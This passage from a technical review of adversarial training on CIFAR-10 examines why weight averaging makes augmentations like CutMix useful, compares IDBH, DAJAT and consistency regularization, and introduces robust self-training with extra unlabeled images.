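Another explanation is that adversarial training already uses most of a network's capacity, leaving little for harder or more varied images. The network has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image, which requires a more complicated function than classifying only the image itself. Theoretical work by Shi and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They found that the network size needed to avoid robust overfitting depends on the smoothness of the function the network has to learn.

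Larger networks do become more robust. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 and, on the same data, 53.24% with a WRN-46-20, which is deeper and twice as wide. Rebuffi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They added CutMix to a training set that already included 500,000 extra photographs. Under the ℓ∞ attack, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, from 65.88% to 66.56%. These differences are small, and each figure comes from the better of two training runs.

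The ℓ2 results fit this explanation too. Robust accuracy is much higher at the usual ℓ2 budget than at the usual ℓ∞ budget, which suggests an easier task that leaves more capacity free. At the ℓ2 budget, CutMix improved even the WRN-28-10 with extra photographs, from 80.08% to 80.96%. When MixUp raised the peak for Wu and colleagues, the attack was also ℓ2.

Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation for the failures when networks were trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues trained eventually became robust on 84% of its training images, so it could fit far more of them than it had when its test robustness peaked. Networks of this size also gained from CutMix on the same 50,000 images once researchers averaged the weights over training, which adds no parameters to the final network.

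## How does averaging the weights make augmentation useful?

Weight averaging means evaluating a running average of a network's weights over training instead of the latest weights. When Rebuffi and colleagues adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CutMix was about one point worse than pad-and-crop without weight averaging and about three points better with it.

### The running average

After each training step, the average θ′ moves a small way towards the current weights θ:

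$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate τ is a number just below 1. Training continues from θ, and θ′ is only for evaluation. The method therefore needs memory for one more copy of the weights but very little extra computation.

Weights from k steps ago make up a share (1−τ)τᵏ of the average, so the average spans about 1/(1−τ) steps. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999, which gives 1,000 steps. With 512 images per batch, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 98 steps, so the average spans roughly ten epochs. The most recent ten epochs supply about 63% of it, and the most recent 30 supply about 95%. At τ = 0.9925, the average spans only 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs. With 128 images per batch instead of 512, an average with τ = 0.999 would span only about two and a half epochs.

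Several groups began using weight averaging in adversarial training at about the same time. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) proposed a version that frequently replaces the network's weights with the average during training. Gowal and colleagues kept the average separate and found that it was more robust than the latest weights. Its robustness also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact moment of early stopping mattered less. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined averaging with self-training, in which a network also learns from the output probabilities of networks trained earlier. Together, the two methods raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across several datasets and attacks.

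Averaging does not prevent robust overfitting by itself, because the earlier, more robust weights make up less and less of the average as training continues. In the 400-epoch runs by Rebuffi and colleagues, the learning rate fell after two-thirds of training, with about 133 epochs left. By the end, weights from before the drop made up only about two millionths of the average. With pad-and-crop, the averaged network therefore also became less robust, but more slowly. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the combination from Chen and colleagues no longer prevented robust overfitting consistently when the averaging settings changed.

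### Equally robust checkpoints with different errors

Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging the weights raised robust accuracy even in their run with 500,000 extra photographs, which did not overfit. Averaging therefore does more than slow robust overfitting.

One proposed explanation is that weight averaging works like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. An ensemble helps most when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. Checkpoints from a single run can meet both conditions if robust accuracy stays level while the weights keep changing. With pad-and-crop, robust accuracy falls soon after the learning rate is cut, so the average includes worse and worse checkpoints. An augmentation that prevents this fall provides many usable checkpoints to average, even if none of them beats the best one from pad-and-crop.

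The first test used MixUp. Without averaging, its checkpoints were less robust than the best one from pad-and-crop, but they did not get worse after the learning-rate cut. With averaging, MixUp overtook pad-and-crop, and its robust accuracy rose until the end of training. The averaged CutMix network also kept improving and reached a higher robust accuracy.

The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack. Every run used the TRADES loss and weight averaging, and each robust accuracy is from the better of two runs. The attack combines AutoAttack's two PGD variants with MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn.

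| Network | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

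CutMix raised robust accuracy for every network, by 1.76 points for ResNet-18 and by about three points or more for the Wide ResNets. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier version of the work, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 ten times with each augmentation, and the scores varied by only 0.39 points with pad-and-crop and 0.24 with CutMix. The largest network's robust accuracy of 60.07% stayed the same under the full AutoAttack. It was the highest score at the time without external data, 2.87 points above the previous best.

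Clean accuracy rose by one to two points for the Wide ResNets but fell by 2.55 points for ResNet-18 and 1.33 for ResNet-34. The smaller networks seem to have had too little capacity to learn the harder images without losing some clean accuracy.

CutMix also helped under the ℓ2 attack, raising robust accuracy from 72.56% to 76.12% for the WRN-28-10 and from 74.50% to 76.66% for the WRN-70-16. Results on other datasets under the ℓ∞ attack were less consistent. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

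| Dataset and network | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.05% | 62.97% | 28.75% | 30.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 59.65% | 65.76% | 30.62% | 33.24% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 53.27% | 53.69% | 21.83% | 23.83% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 92.87% | 94.52% | 56.83% | 57.32% |

On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little gain, because SVHN pictures often show neighbouring digits as well as the one to be classified, and a pasted patch can make it unclear which digit the label refers to.

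### Do the checkpoints behave like an ensemble?

If the hypothesis is right, averaging should help least with the augmentations that leave the most robust overfitting. The four augmentations that Rebuffi and colleagues compared fit this pattern. Averaging added 0.78 points with pad-and-crop and 2.05 with Cutout, and models trained with either one overfit. It added 3.14 points with CutMix when the patches had a fixed size, about 5 when their size was random, and up to 5.79 with MixUp.

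Averaging brought an even larger gain without augmentation, from 42.27% to 49.74%, even though robust overfitting should be worst there. This does not fit the pattern, and Rebuffi and colleagues do not explain it. Averaging may have a separate benefit early in training, when the learning rate is high and each step overshoots a little. It cancels much of that noise, as a lower learning rate would. A network that quickly memorizes its training images has to stop training early, so it would benefit most. Consistent with this, Gowal and colleagues' averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy early in training.

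Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from a single run without weight averaging to see whether they made different mistakes. The three had almost the same robust accuracy, but on average each failed on 888 of the 10,000 test images while the other two classified those images correctly under attack. A majority vote would get those images right, because an attacker would have to fool two checkpoints with the same perturbation. But a vote can also lose images that only one checkpoint gets right, so the potential gain is not simply 8.9 points.

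Rebuffi and colleagues next tested true ensembles, training two WRN-28-10 networks independently, stopping both early and averaging their predictions. Each ensemble's robust accuracy was 55.69% with pad-and-crop and 56.35% with CutMix. The researchers reported gains over a single network of 1.25 points for pad-and-crop and 3.82 for CutMix, and concluded that CutMix produces more varied networks.

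That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the single pad-and-crop network's score of 54.44% is with weight averaging, while the single CutMix network's score of about 52.5% must be without it. Without averaging, the single pad-and-crop network scores 53.66%. Measured from that score, the pad-and-crop pair gained about two points, and the CutMix pair still gained nearly twice as much.

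With CutMix, the averaged weights from one run beat an ensemble of two runs (57.50% against 56.35%), but with pad-and-crop they did worse than the ensemble (54.44% against 55.69%). The hypothesis predicts this, since a CutMix run has many good checkpoints to average and a pad-and-crop run has few.

Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the decay rate, τ. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising with τ up to 0.999, the highest value they tried. With pad-and-crop, it was highest at τ = 0.9925. The best pad-and-crop checkpoints come in a short period after the learning-rate cut. An average over 1.4 epochs (τ = 0.9925) can fit inside that period, but one over ten epochs (τ = 0.999) also includes weights from before the cut or from well into the later decline in robust accuracy.

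This experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also shows a small bias in the main comparison. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999 for both augmentations, which is the best value for CutMix but not for pad-and-crop, so part of CutMix's three-point advantage may come from the choice of τ.

### Why average weights instead of predictions?

An ensemble of 1,000 checkpoints would need 1,000 predictions for every image, while a single network with their averaged weights needs only one. Because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, the average of two good networks can be useless, but averaging works when the checkpoints have similar weights.

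Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a short proof. Let θ₁ to θ_M be the weights of M checkpoints, θ̄ their average and f(x, θ) the network's output. For weights close to θ̄,

$$f(x,\theta_m) \;\approx\; f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m-\bar\theta)$$

Averaging both sides over the M checkpoints removes the last term, because the checkpoints' deviations from their average sum to zero. The average prediction is therefore almost the same as the prediction of the averaged weights. The remaining difference is proportional to the square of the largest distance between a checkpoint and the average, so halving the distances reduces the difference to about a quarter.

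Rebuffi and colleagues made a similar argument but justified it by the known tendency of adversarially trained networks to be locally linear. Research on that tendency mainly concerns how a network responds to small changes in the image, whereas the argument depends on the network being nearly linear in its weights, which is a separate property. The proof by Ramé and colleagues supplies the missing justification, provided that the checkpoints are close enough.

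In ordinary training, averaging the weights of a network's checkpoints seems to have a similar effect to averaging their predictions. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) compared the two on random pairs of checkpoints from runs that used both labeled and unlabeled images. Averaging the predictions reduced the error by 0.9 points and averaging the weights reduced it by 1.2, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. Rebuffi and colleagues did not make this comparison under adversarial attack. Their ensembles came from independent runs, so their results don't directly show that an averaged network makes the same predictions as an ensemble of its own checkpoints.

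Ramé and colleagues also worked out how much averaging should help. For squared error, the expected error of the averaged network is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov} + O(\Delta^2)$$

Here, bias is the error of the typical prediction, var is how much a single network's prediction varies around it, and cov is the covariance between the predictions of two networks. The last term depends on the distance Δ between the networks and their average. Averaging never reduces the bias, but if the last term is small, the averaged network's error is lower than a single network's by (1 − 1/M)(var − cov). This reduction is zero when all the networks make identical predictions, because cov then equals var.

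The formula assumes that all the networks are equally good on average, and robust overfitting violates this assumption. Ramé and colleagues developed the formula for test images that differ in kind from the training images, such as drawings instead of photographs, so applying it to adversarial attacks is an analogy.

### Why patches work better than blends

Averaging helped MixUp more than it helped CutMix with fixed patches, but MixUp's robust accuracy was still only about one point above pad-and-crop, compared with three points for CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues also tested RICAP, which joins pieces of four images, and SmoothMix, which combines two images using a patch with soft edges. Both did better than MixUp, as did Cutout.

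With averaging, MixUp worked best at α = 0.2, and its robust accuracy fell steadily as α rose and the blending became stronger. Cutout and CutMix, however, worked best with a large patch, about 20 pixels wide.

The ensemble account explains part of this. Strong blending causes underfitting, and if the resulting weak checkpoints fail on the same images, averaging their weights cannot correct those errors. Training with CutMix produces better checkpoints to average.

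Rebuffi and colleagues hypothesized that blending weakens the checkpoints because it damages low-level features such as edges and textures, which patches largely preserve.

Blending also makes the attack stronger relative to the image. An equal blend of a cat and a dog halves the contrast of each, but the attacker may still change every value by 8/255, so the perturbation is twice as large relative to the cat's edges. This could make strong blends too hard to learn even if the network could easily separate the two images. A pasted patch avoids this problem because it keeps its full contrast.

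Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the hypothesis with RandAugment. They identified inverting, posterizing and solarizing, which inverts only the brighter pixels, as harmful. Solarizing gave robust accuracy 2.15 points below the median operation at one strength, but 0.49 points above it at the other. They removed these three operations and tuned RandAugment again. With averaging, its robust accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.51%, and adding CutMix brought it to 58.09%, 0.59 points above CutMix alone.

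The test confirms that some of the removed operations were harmful, but it gives little evidence about why. Posterizing damages fine gradations of brightness, as the hypothesis requires, but inversion leaves edges intact. The 0.59-point gain is also the best result from a search over 12 settings, so some of it may be luck.

### Flat minima or an ensemble?

Chen and colleagues gave a different explanation for why averaging helps. In their view, it leads to a flatter minimum, meaning a set of weights around which the loss rises only slowly. The minimum of the loss on test images lies in a slightly different place from the minimum on training images. Even a small shift can raise the test loss a lot at a sharp minimum, but much less at a flat one.

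Flatness and robustness tend to occur together. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness by how much the loss on attacked test images rose when they changed a network's weights at random. Across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss itself. Networks became sharper as they overfit, and early stopping selected flatter ones. AutoAugment prevented robust overfitting in these experiments and made the network flatter, reducing the rise from 1.21 to 0.49.

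Weight averaging did not have the same flattening effect. It raised final robust accuracy from 37.2% to 40.0%, but the network became slightly sharper under random changes to the weights, with the rise in loss going from 1.21 to 1.28. It became slightly flatter under the most harmful small changes, where the rise in loss went from 6.48 to 5.98. Stutz and colleagues measured robustness on only 1,000 images, and they measured flatness at the end of training, when the averaged network had also overfit. Averaging might still make networks flatter near their peak robustness, but these figures count against the view that it helps by finding flatter minima.

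Ramé and colleagues raised another objection based on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that directly seeks flat minima. In their tests on unfamiliar kinds of images, SAM found minima at least about as flat as averaging did but had lower accuracy. They also cited results on five datasets, where mean accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training, 64.5% with SAM and 66.9% with weight averaging. Combining SAM with averaging gave only 65.5%. Checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar predictions, so combining them in an ensemble would improve accuracy less.

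The two explanations are closer than they appear. Let f_m be the prediction of checkpoint m for an image with correct value y, and let f̄ be the average prediction, which is nearly the prediction of the averaged weights. For squared error,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2 \;-\; (\bar f-y)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the improvement from averaging, and the right side measures how much the checkpoints disagree, which is also what an ensemble benefits from. The checkpoints lie on the slopes of a valley in the loss surface, and their average lies nearer the bottom. The improvement is larger when the valley is steeper in the directions that separate the checkpoints. Averaging can therefore find a better point even if the surface there is no flatter, and a method that flattens the valley first may reduce the improvement from averaging.

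Two papers from 2025 give further reason not to treat flatness as an explanation in itself. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that networks trained with data augmentation or other regularization often ended in sharper minima and could still generalize better. The paper did not focus on adversarial training, but its result differs from what Stutz and colleagues found for AutoAugment. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proved that a small network can fit noisy labels at an arbitrarily flat minimum. As the network's predictions become extremely confident, the logistic loss approaches zero and its surface flattens, even though the network has only memorized the noise. Training did not reach such solutions in the paper's experiments, and the paper also proved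 that, under further assumptions, flatness can imply good generalization in parts of the data.

Both accounts were still in use in 2026. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) says the common intuition is that averaging leads to flatter regions, while *EMASAM* (2026) describes a running average as an approximate ensemble of recent models. *MEAT* (2024) gives a third account, in which robust overfitting produces abnormally large or small weights. Since averaging only dilutes these extreme values, the method takes the median of past weights.

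The evidence supports the ensemble account of augmentation's effect better than the flatness account. The ensemble account correctly predicts that CutMix benefits from a weight average with a longer memory than pad-and-crop does, and that averaging still helps when there is no robust overfitting to prevent. Flatness may still matter for adversarial training in other ways. AWP, which trains against harmful changes to the weights, raised peak robust accuracy without averaging.

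Catastrophic overfitting also casts doubt on flatness as a guide to robustness. In this failure, a network trained against an attack with only one gradient step can abruptly lose its robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that the training loss is nearly flat along the line from the robust weights to the failed ones, so a flat surface does not keep the network robust. The paper proposes monitoring robustness during training and resetting the network to the running average of its weights when robustness fails. Pulling the weights towards the average continuously, even with moderate strength, destroyed training because it also undid useful learning.

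## Can augmentations designed for adversarial training do better?

Cutout, MixUp, CutMix and AutoAugment were designed for ordinary training and tuned for clean accuracy. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) showed that an augmentation tuned for adversarial training can raise robust accuracy by about 2.5 points, even without weight averaging. They developed it by studying two properties of augmentations, hardness and diversity.

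### Hardness and diversity

Hardness measures how much an augmentation helps an attacker. Li and Spratling adversarially trained a network M without augmentation, then attacked it on the test images before and after augmenting them:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

M's robust accuracy on the original images was 46.93%. Rotating the images by 3 degrees lowered it to about 45%, a hardness of 1.04, and rotating them by 31 degrees lowered it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.1. The hardness measure is adapted from *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), a study of ordinary training.

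Li and Spratling then trained a WRN-34-1, a network one-tenth as wide as a WRN-34-10, with each of 12 image operations at several levels of hardness. Robust overfitting became milder as hardness increased. A few operations raised both clean and robust accuracy at low hardness. At moderate hardness, clean accuracy usually fell while robust accuracy still rose, and at high hardness both fell. Some operations did not fit this pattern. For example, reducing colour until the images were nearly grey made them easier to attack, but training on them was no better than training without augmentation.

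Diversity is the variety of changes that an augmentation makes. To separate its effect from that of hardness, Li and Spratling compared two versions of Cutout with patches of the same size. One kept the patch in the same position throughout training, and the other moved it at random. The moving patch greatly reduced robust overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy at almost every level of hardness. Choosing each image's operation from a larger pool, with hardness held roughly constant, also helped. Varying the strength of a single operation was less useful, as it raised clean accuracy for almost all operations but robust accuracy for only three.

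Two later papers support the point about variety on other kinds of data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Changing the contrast was the only operation that improved robustness by itself. Solarizing and two other operations were harmful alone but improved robustness as part of RandAugment's larger pool. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) used images that record many wavelengths of light. Rotation alone helped slightly, no other single operation helped consistently, and robustness rose steadily as the pool of operations grew.

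### The IDBH scheme

Li and Spratling built these findings into a scheme called Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH), which changes images in four steps. It flips half the images left to right, crops and moves most of them, applies one random change of colour or shape, and may blank out a random rectangle.

IDBH's cropping step, Cropshift, replaces pad-and-crop. It removes a chosen total of rows and columns, divided at random among the four sides, and places the remaining rectangle anywhere in a black 32×32 frame. Pad-and-crop has fewer possible results because the part cut off determines where the rest ends up. When Li and Spratling put pad-and-crop back into IDBH and tuned its strength, robust accuracy fell from 50.74% to 50.15%, so most of IDBH's benefit must come from the other steps or from the tuning.

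They chose the settings by searching 80 combinations for each network. For a PreAct ResNet-18, the best version removed up to ten rows and columns and blanked out 2% to 33% of the image. The "strong" variant blanks out part of every image, and the "weak" variant does so for half. For the much smaller WRN-34-1, the best version removed at most five rows and columns and blanked out nothing. AutoAugment, with the same settings for both networks, raised the PreAct ResNet-18's best robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered the WRN-34-1's by 2.5. This is good evidence that the right augmentation strength depends on the network's capacity.

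The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Augmentation | Best | Final | Best, with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% | 48.94% | 51.73% |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% |

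Without averaging, the best checkpoint with strong IDBH had 2.5 points higher robust accuracy than early-stopped pad-and-crop, and the final checkpoint was 1.8 points higher. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.50% to 83.96%. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) repeated the IDBH experiment and obtained almost the same robust accuracies, 50.66% at the best checkpoint and 50.00% at the final one.

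In Li and Spratling's experiments, unlike those of Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix also beat pad-and-crop without averaging. Li and Spratling tuned CutMix for each network, which may explain the difference. Averaging added less than a point to CutMix, compared with about five points for Rebuffi and colleagues. One possible reason is that Li and Spratling used smaller batches, so at the same decay rate their average would have covered fewer epochs.

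On a WRN-34-10, IDBH raised the best robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83%, although Li and Spratling lacked the resources to tune it for that network. Robust overfitting still occurred, with robust accuracy falling to 54.01% by the end of training.

The search took 412 GPU-hours for the PreAct ResNet-18 because each combination requires a full run of adversarial training. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, reduced this to 9 hours by training a second network to choose the augmentations during a single run. For each image, this policy network assigns a probability to every option in each of four augmentation steps like those of IDBH. Its training favours augmentations that make the image easier to attack, but penalizes those that make it hard for a network trained on unaltered images to recognize. Another term in the training objective keeps the probabilities from concentrating on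 a few options. The paper reports higher robust accuracy than IDBH across several datasets and networks.

### Training on simple and complex augmentations together

IDBH limits how far an augmented image can depart from the original. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, kept AutoAugment's stronger changes and altered the training method instead. They argued that AutoAugment reduces overfitting by adding variety, but also makes the training images less like the test images. Adding AutoAugment to their baseline lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 55.58% to 53.99%. Using it for only half of each batch gave 54.15%.

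Their method, DAJAT, makes three versions of each image. Version x₀ has only pad-and-crop and flips, while x₁ and x₂ also have random AutoAugment changes. The training program attacks each version separately and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{TRADES}(x_k,y)\;+\;w\cdot\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x_0),f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the three predictions from their mean. It is zero when the predictions are identical, so this term encourages the network to make the same prediction for all three versions. The weight w was between 1 and 3.

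The simple and complex versions also use separate batch normalization. A batch normalization layer rescales each internal feature by its mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. AutoAugment changes brightness and colour, so the right rescaling for its images can be wrong for ordinary ones. DAJAT therefore keeps one set of these values for x₀ and another for x₁ and x₂. The three versions share all other weights. At test time, the network uses the values for x₀.

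To save time, Addepalli and colleagues used two steps per attack instead of ten. They raised the perturbation budget gradually from 0 to 8/255 because two-step attacks can make training fail on large networks. They also used AWP and weight averaging. An epoch took about as long as an epoch of ordinary TRADES training with AWP.

Trained for 200 epochs, with the number of attack steps gradually increasing to five, a WRN-34-10 reached 57.81% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.71% clean accuracy. TRADES with AWP, averaging and pad-and-crop reached 56.17% and 85.36% in the same number of epochs, which is 1.6 and 3.4 points lower.

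Robust accuracy depended on separate normalization. In a 110-epoch run, using a single set of normalization values for all versions lowered robust accuracy from 57.22% to 53.86% under GAMA, a gradient-based attack that gave results close to AutoAttack's. Keeping separate values but testing with those for the complex versions lowered it to 44.45%.

It is less clear how much AutoAugment's variety improves robustness. On a ResNet-18, training with one simple and one complex version of each image gave 51.27% robust accuracy under GAMA. For two simple versions, Addepalli and colleagues report 49.88% in one experiment and 51.30% in another, and do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, a single complex version added nothing to robust accuracy. With two complex versions, the gain over simple ones was 0.6 points. The gain in clean accuracy is more certain, since the complex versions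 raised it by at least a point in each of these comparisons.

### Matching predictions under attack

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, also encouraged a network to give similar predictions for different versions of an image, but they compared the predictions after the attack. Their method augments each image twice with AutoAugment (including pad-and-crop, flips and Cutout), attacks each version separately to find δ₁ and δ₂, and minimizes

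$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}L(x_i+\delta_i,y)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f(x_1+\delta_1),\,\hat f(x_2+\delta_2)\big)$$

Here λ is usually 1, and f̂ is the network's prediction after dividing its raw outputs by 0.5, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident, and this correction increases the differences between their predictions.

The idea is that a network's mistakes under attack contain information about the image. In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted whichever incorrect class it had rated most probable for the unattacked image. The loss encourages these likely mistakes to stay the same across different augmentations of an image.

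Matching predictions on clean images lowered robust accuracy. Under PGD-100, Tack and colleagues measured 55.18% with AutoAugment alone, 53.11% when they matched clean predictions and 56.38% when they matched attacked ones. DAJAT matches clean predictions without such a loss, perhaps because its TRADES term already keeps each clean prediction close to the attacked one.

On a WRN-34-10, AutoAugment and the consistency loss together raised final robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.62% to 52.36%. The gain at the best checkpoint was smaller, from 51.24% to 54.08%. When Tack and colleagues used TRADES instead of PGD training, the best checkpoint hardly improved, from 53.02% to 53.11%, so the method added little beyond what early stopping could achieve.

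The consistency loss may also contribute less to robustness than AutoAugment does. Tack and colleagues tested the two separately only under PGD, which Li and Spratling found to overestimate the robustness of networks trained with AutoAugment. In Li and Spratling's runs, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment alone ended training with 48.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.57% for Tack and colleagues' full method on the same type of network. Because the runs come from different groups, the comparison could hide a small benefit from the consistency loss, but it shows no sign of a large one.

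### Comparison on the same network

All of these methods were tested with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, except for CutMix, which Rebuffi and colleagues tested with a similarly strong combination of attacks.

| Method | Epochs | Averaging | AWP | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop, PGD training | 200 | no | no | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| AutoAugment with consistency loss | 200 | no | no | 89.93% | 54.08% |
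| IDBH | 200 | no | no | 88.61% | 55.83% |
| Pad-and-crop, TRADES | 200 | yes | yes | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| IDBH | 200 | yes | no | 89.04% | 57.70% |
| DAJAT | 200 | yes | yes | 88.71% | 57.81% |
| CutMix, TRADES | 400 | yes | no | 86.18% | 58.09% |
| IDBH | 200 | yes | yes | 89.00% | 58.16% |

Among the methods without averaging or AWP, IDBH has the highest robust accuracy. Once averaging is included, IDBH, DAJAT and CutMix are within half a point, which is too close to rank. Li and Spratling chose their best checkpoints by attacking the test images, which favours IDBH slightly. CutMix was trained for twice as many epochs, and it seems to need the longer training. In a 110-epoch comparison by Addepalli and colleagues, it reached 57.60% under PGD-40, compared with 60.97% for DAJAT.

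How well CutMix works also depends on the network's activation function. On a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with CutMix, Addepalli and colleagues reached 49.18% under GAMA with the smooth Swish function, but 46.6% with the more common ReLU.

Pad-and-crop with averaging and AWP is only 1.5 to 2 points below the best of these methods in robust accuracy. Better augmentation therefore helps, but averaging and AWP provide part of the same benefit without it. The advantage of better augmentation is larger in clean accuracy, at more than three points for IDBH and DAJAT.

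### The best results from the original images alone

In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid attacks during training. They trained a separate network to produce perturbations that mislead classifiers, replacing the target classifier with a new, randomly initialized one in every epoch. They then froze this generator and used it as an augmentation. A WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% under PGD. The other augmentations they tested without adversarial training were far less robust, with none exceeding 14%, but ordinary adversarial training with early stopping was more robust.

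*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains one network to classify images and to model their distribution, so it can also generate them. The paper reports 90.39% clean accuracy with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy 6.38 points above the best earlier adversarial training method in its comparison. This gain is much larger than any from augmentation, but the model was not on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026.

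At that date, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench without external or generated images was a WRN-34-20 with 58.09% robust accuracy. The next two were WRN-34-10 models, one with 58.04% and the other, DAJAT, with 57.81%. The leaderboard omits the 58.16% IDBH model and the 60.07% CutMix model, so it understates what researchers have achieved with the original 50,000 images. Even the CutMix model, a WRN-70-16, is less robust than the much smaller WRN-28-10 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with 500,000 additional photographs.

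## How much do extra unlabeled photographs help?

On CIFAR-10, adding about 500,000 photographs without human labels raises robust accuracy by seven to nine points, more than twice the gain from the best augmentations. In May and June 2019, four groups independently showed that training on unlabeled images can make a network more robust, and two of them reached record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way.

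### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, called their method robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, without attacks, on the labeled images.
2. Use this classifier to give every unlabeled image a pseudo-label, the class it rates most probable.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets of images together.

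The first classifier does not need to be robust, because it only labels unattacked images, and ordinary training makes it more accurate on those images. Carmon and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the robust network they trained afterwards.

The final network minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TRADES}(x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}\mathrm{TRADES}(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

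where the second sum covers the ñ extra images x̃ and their pseudo-labels ỹ. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra images. As there were ten times as many extra images, each counted one-tenth as much as an original (w = 0.1).

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million color pictures of 32×32 pixels. Its creators gathered them by entering nouns into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a small subset of this collection, checked and labeled by people, so the extra images matched it in size and origin. But most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the search words are a poor guide to what a picture contains.

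Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with 11 classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. It could tell CIFAR-10 images from other images 93.8% of the time. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 50,000 images that the classifier most confidently assigned to it. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, but Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90% to 95% of the 500,000 images were relevant.

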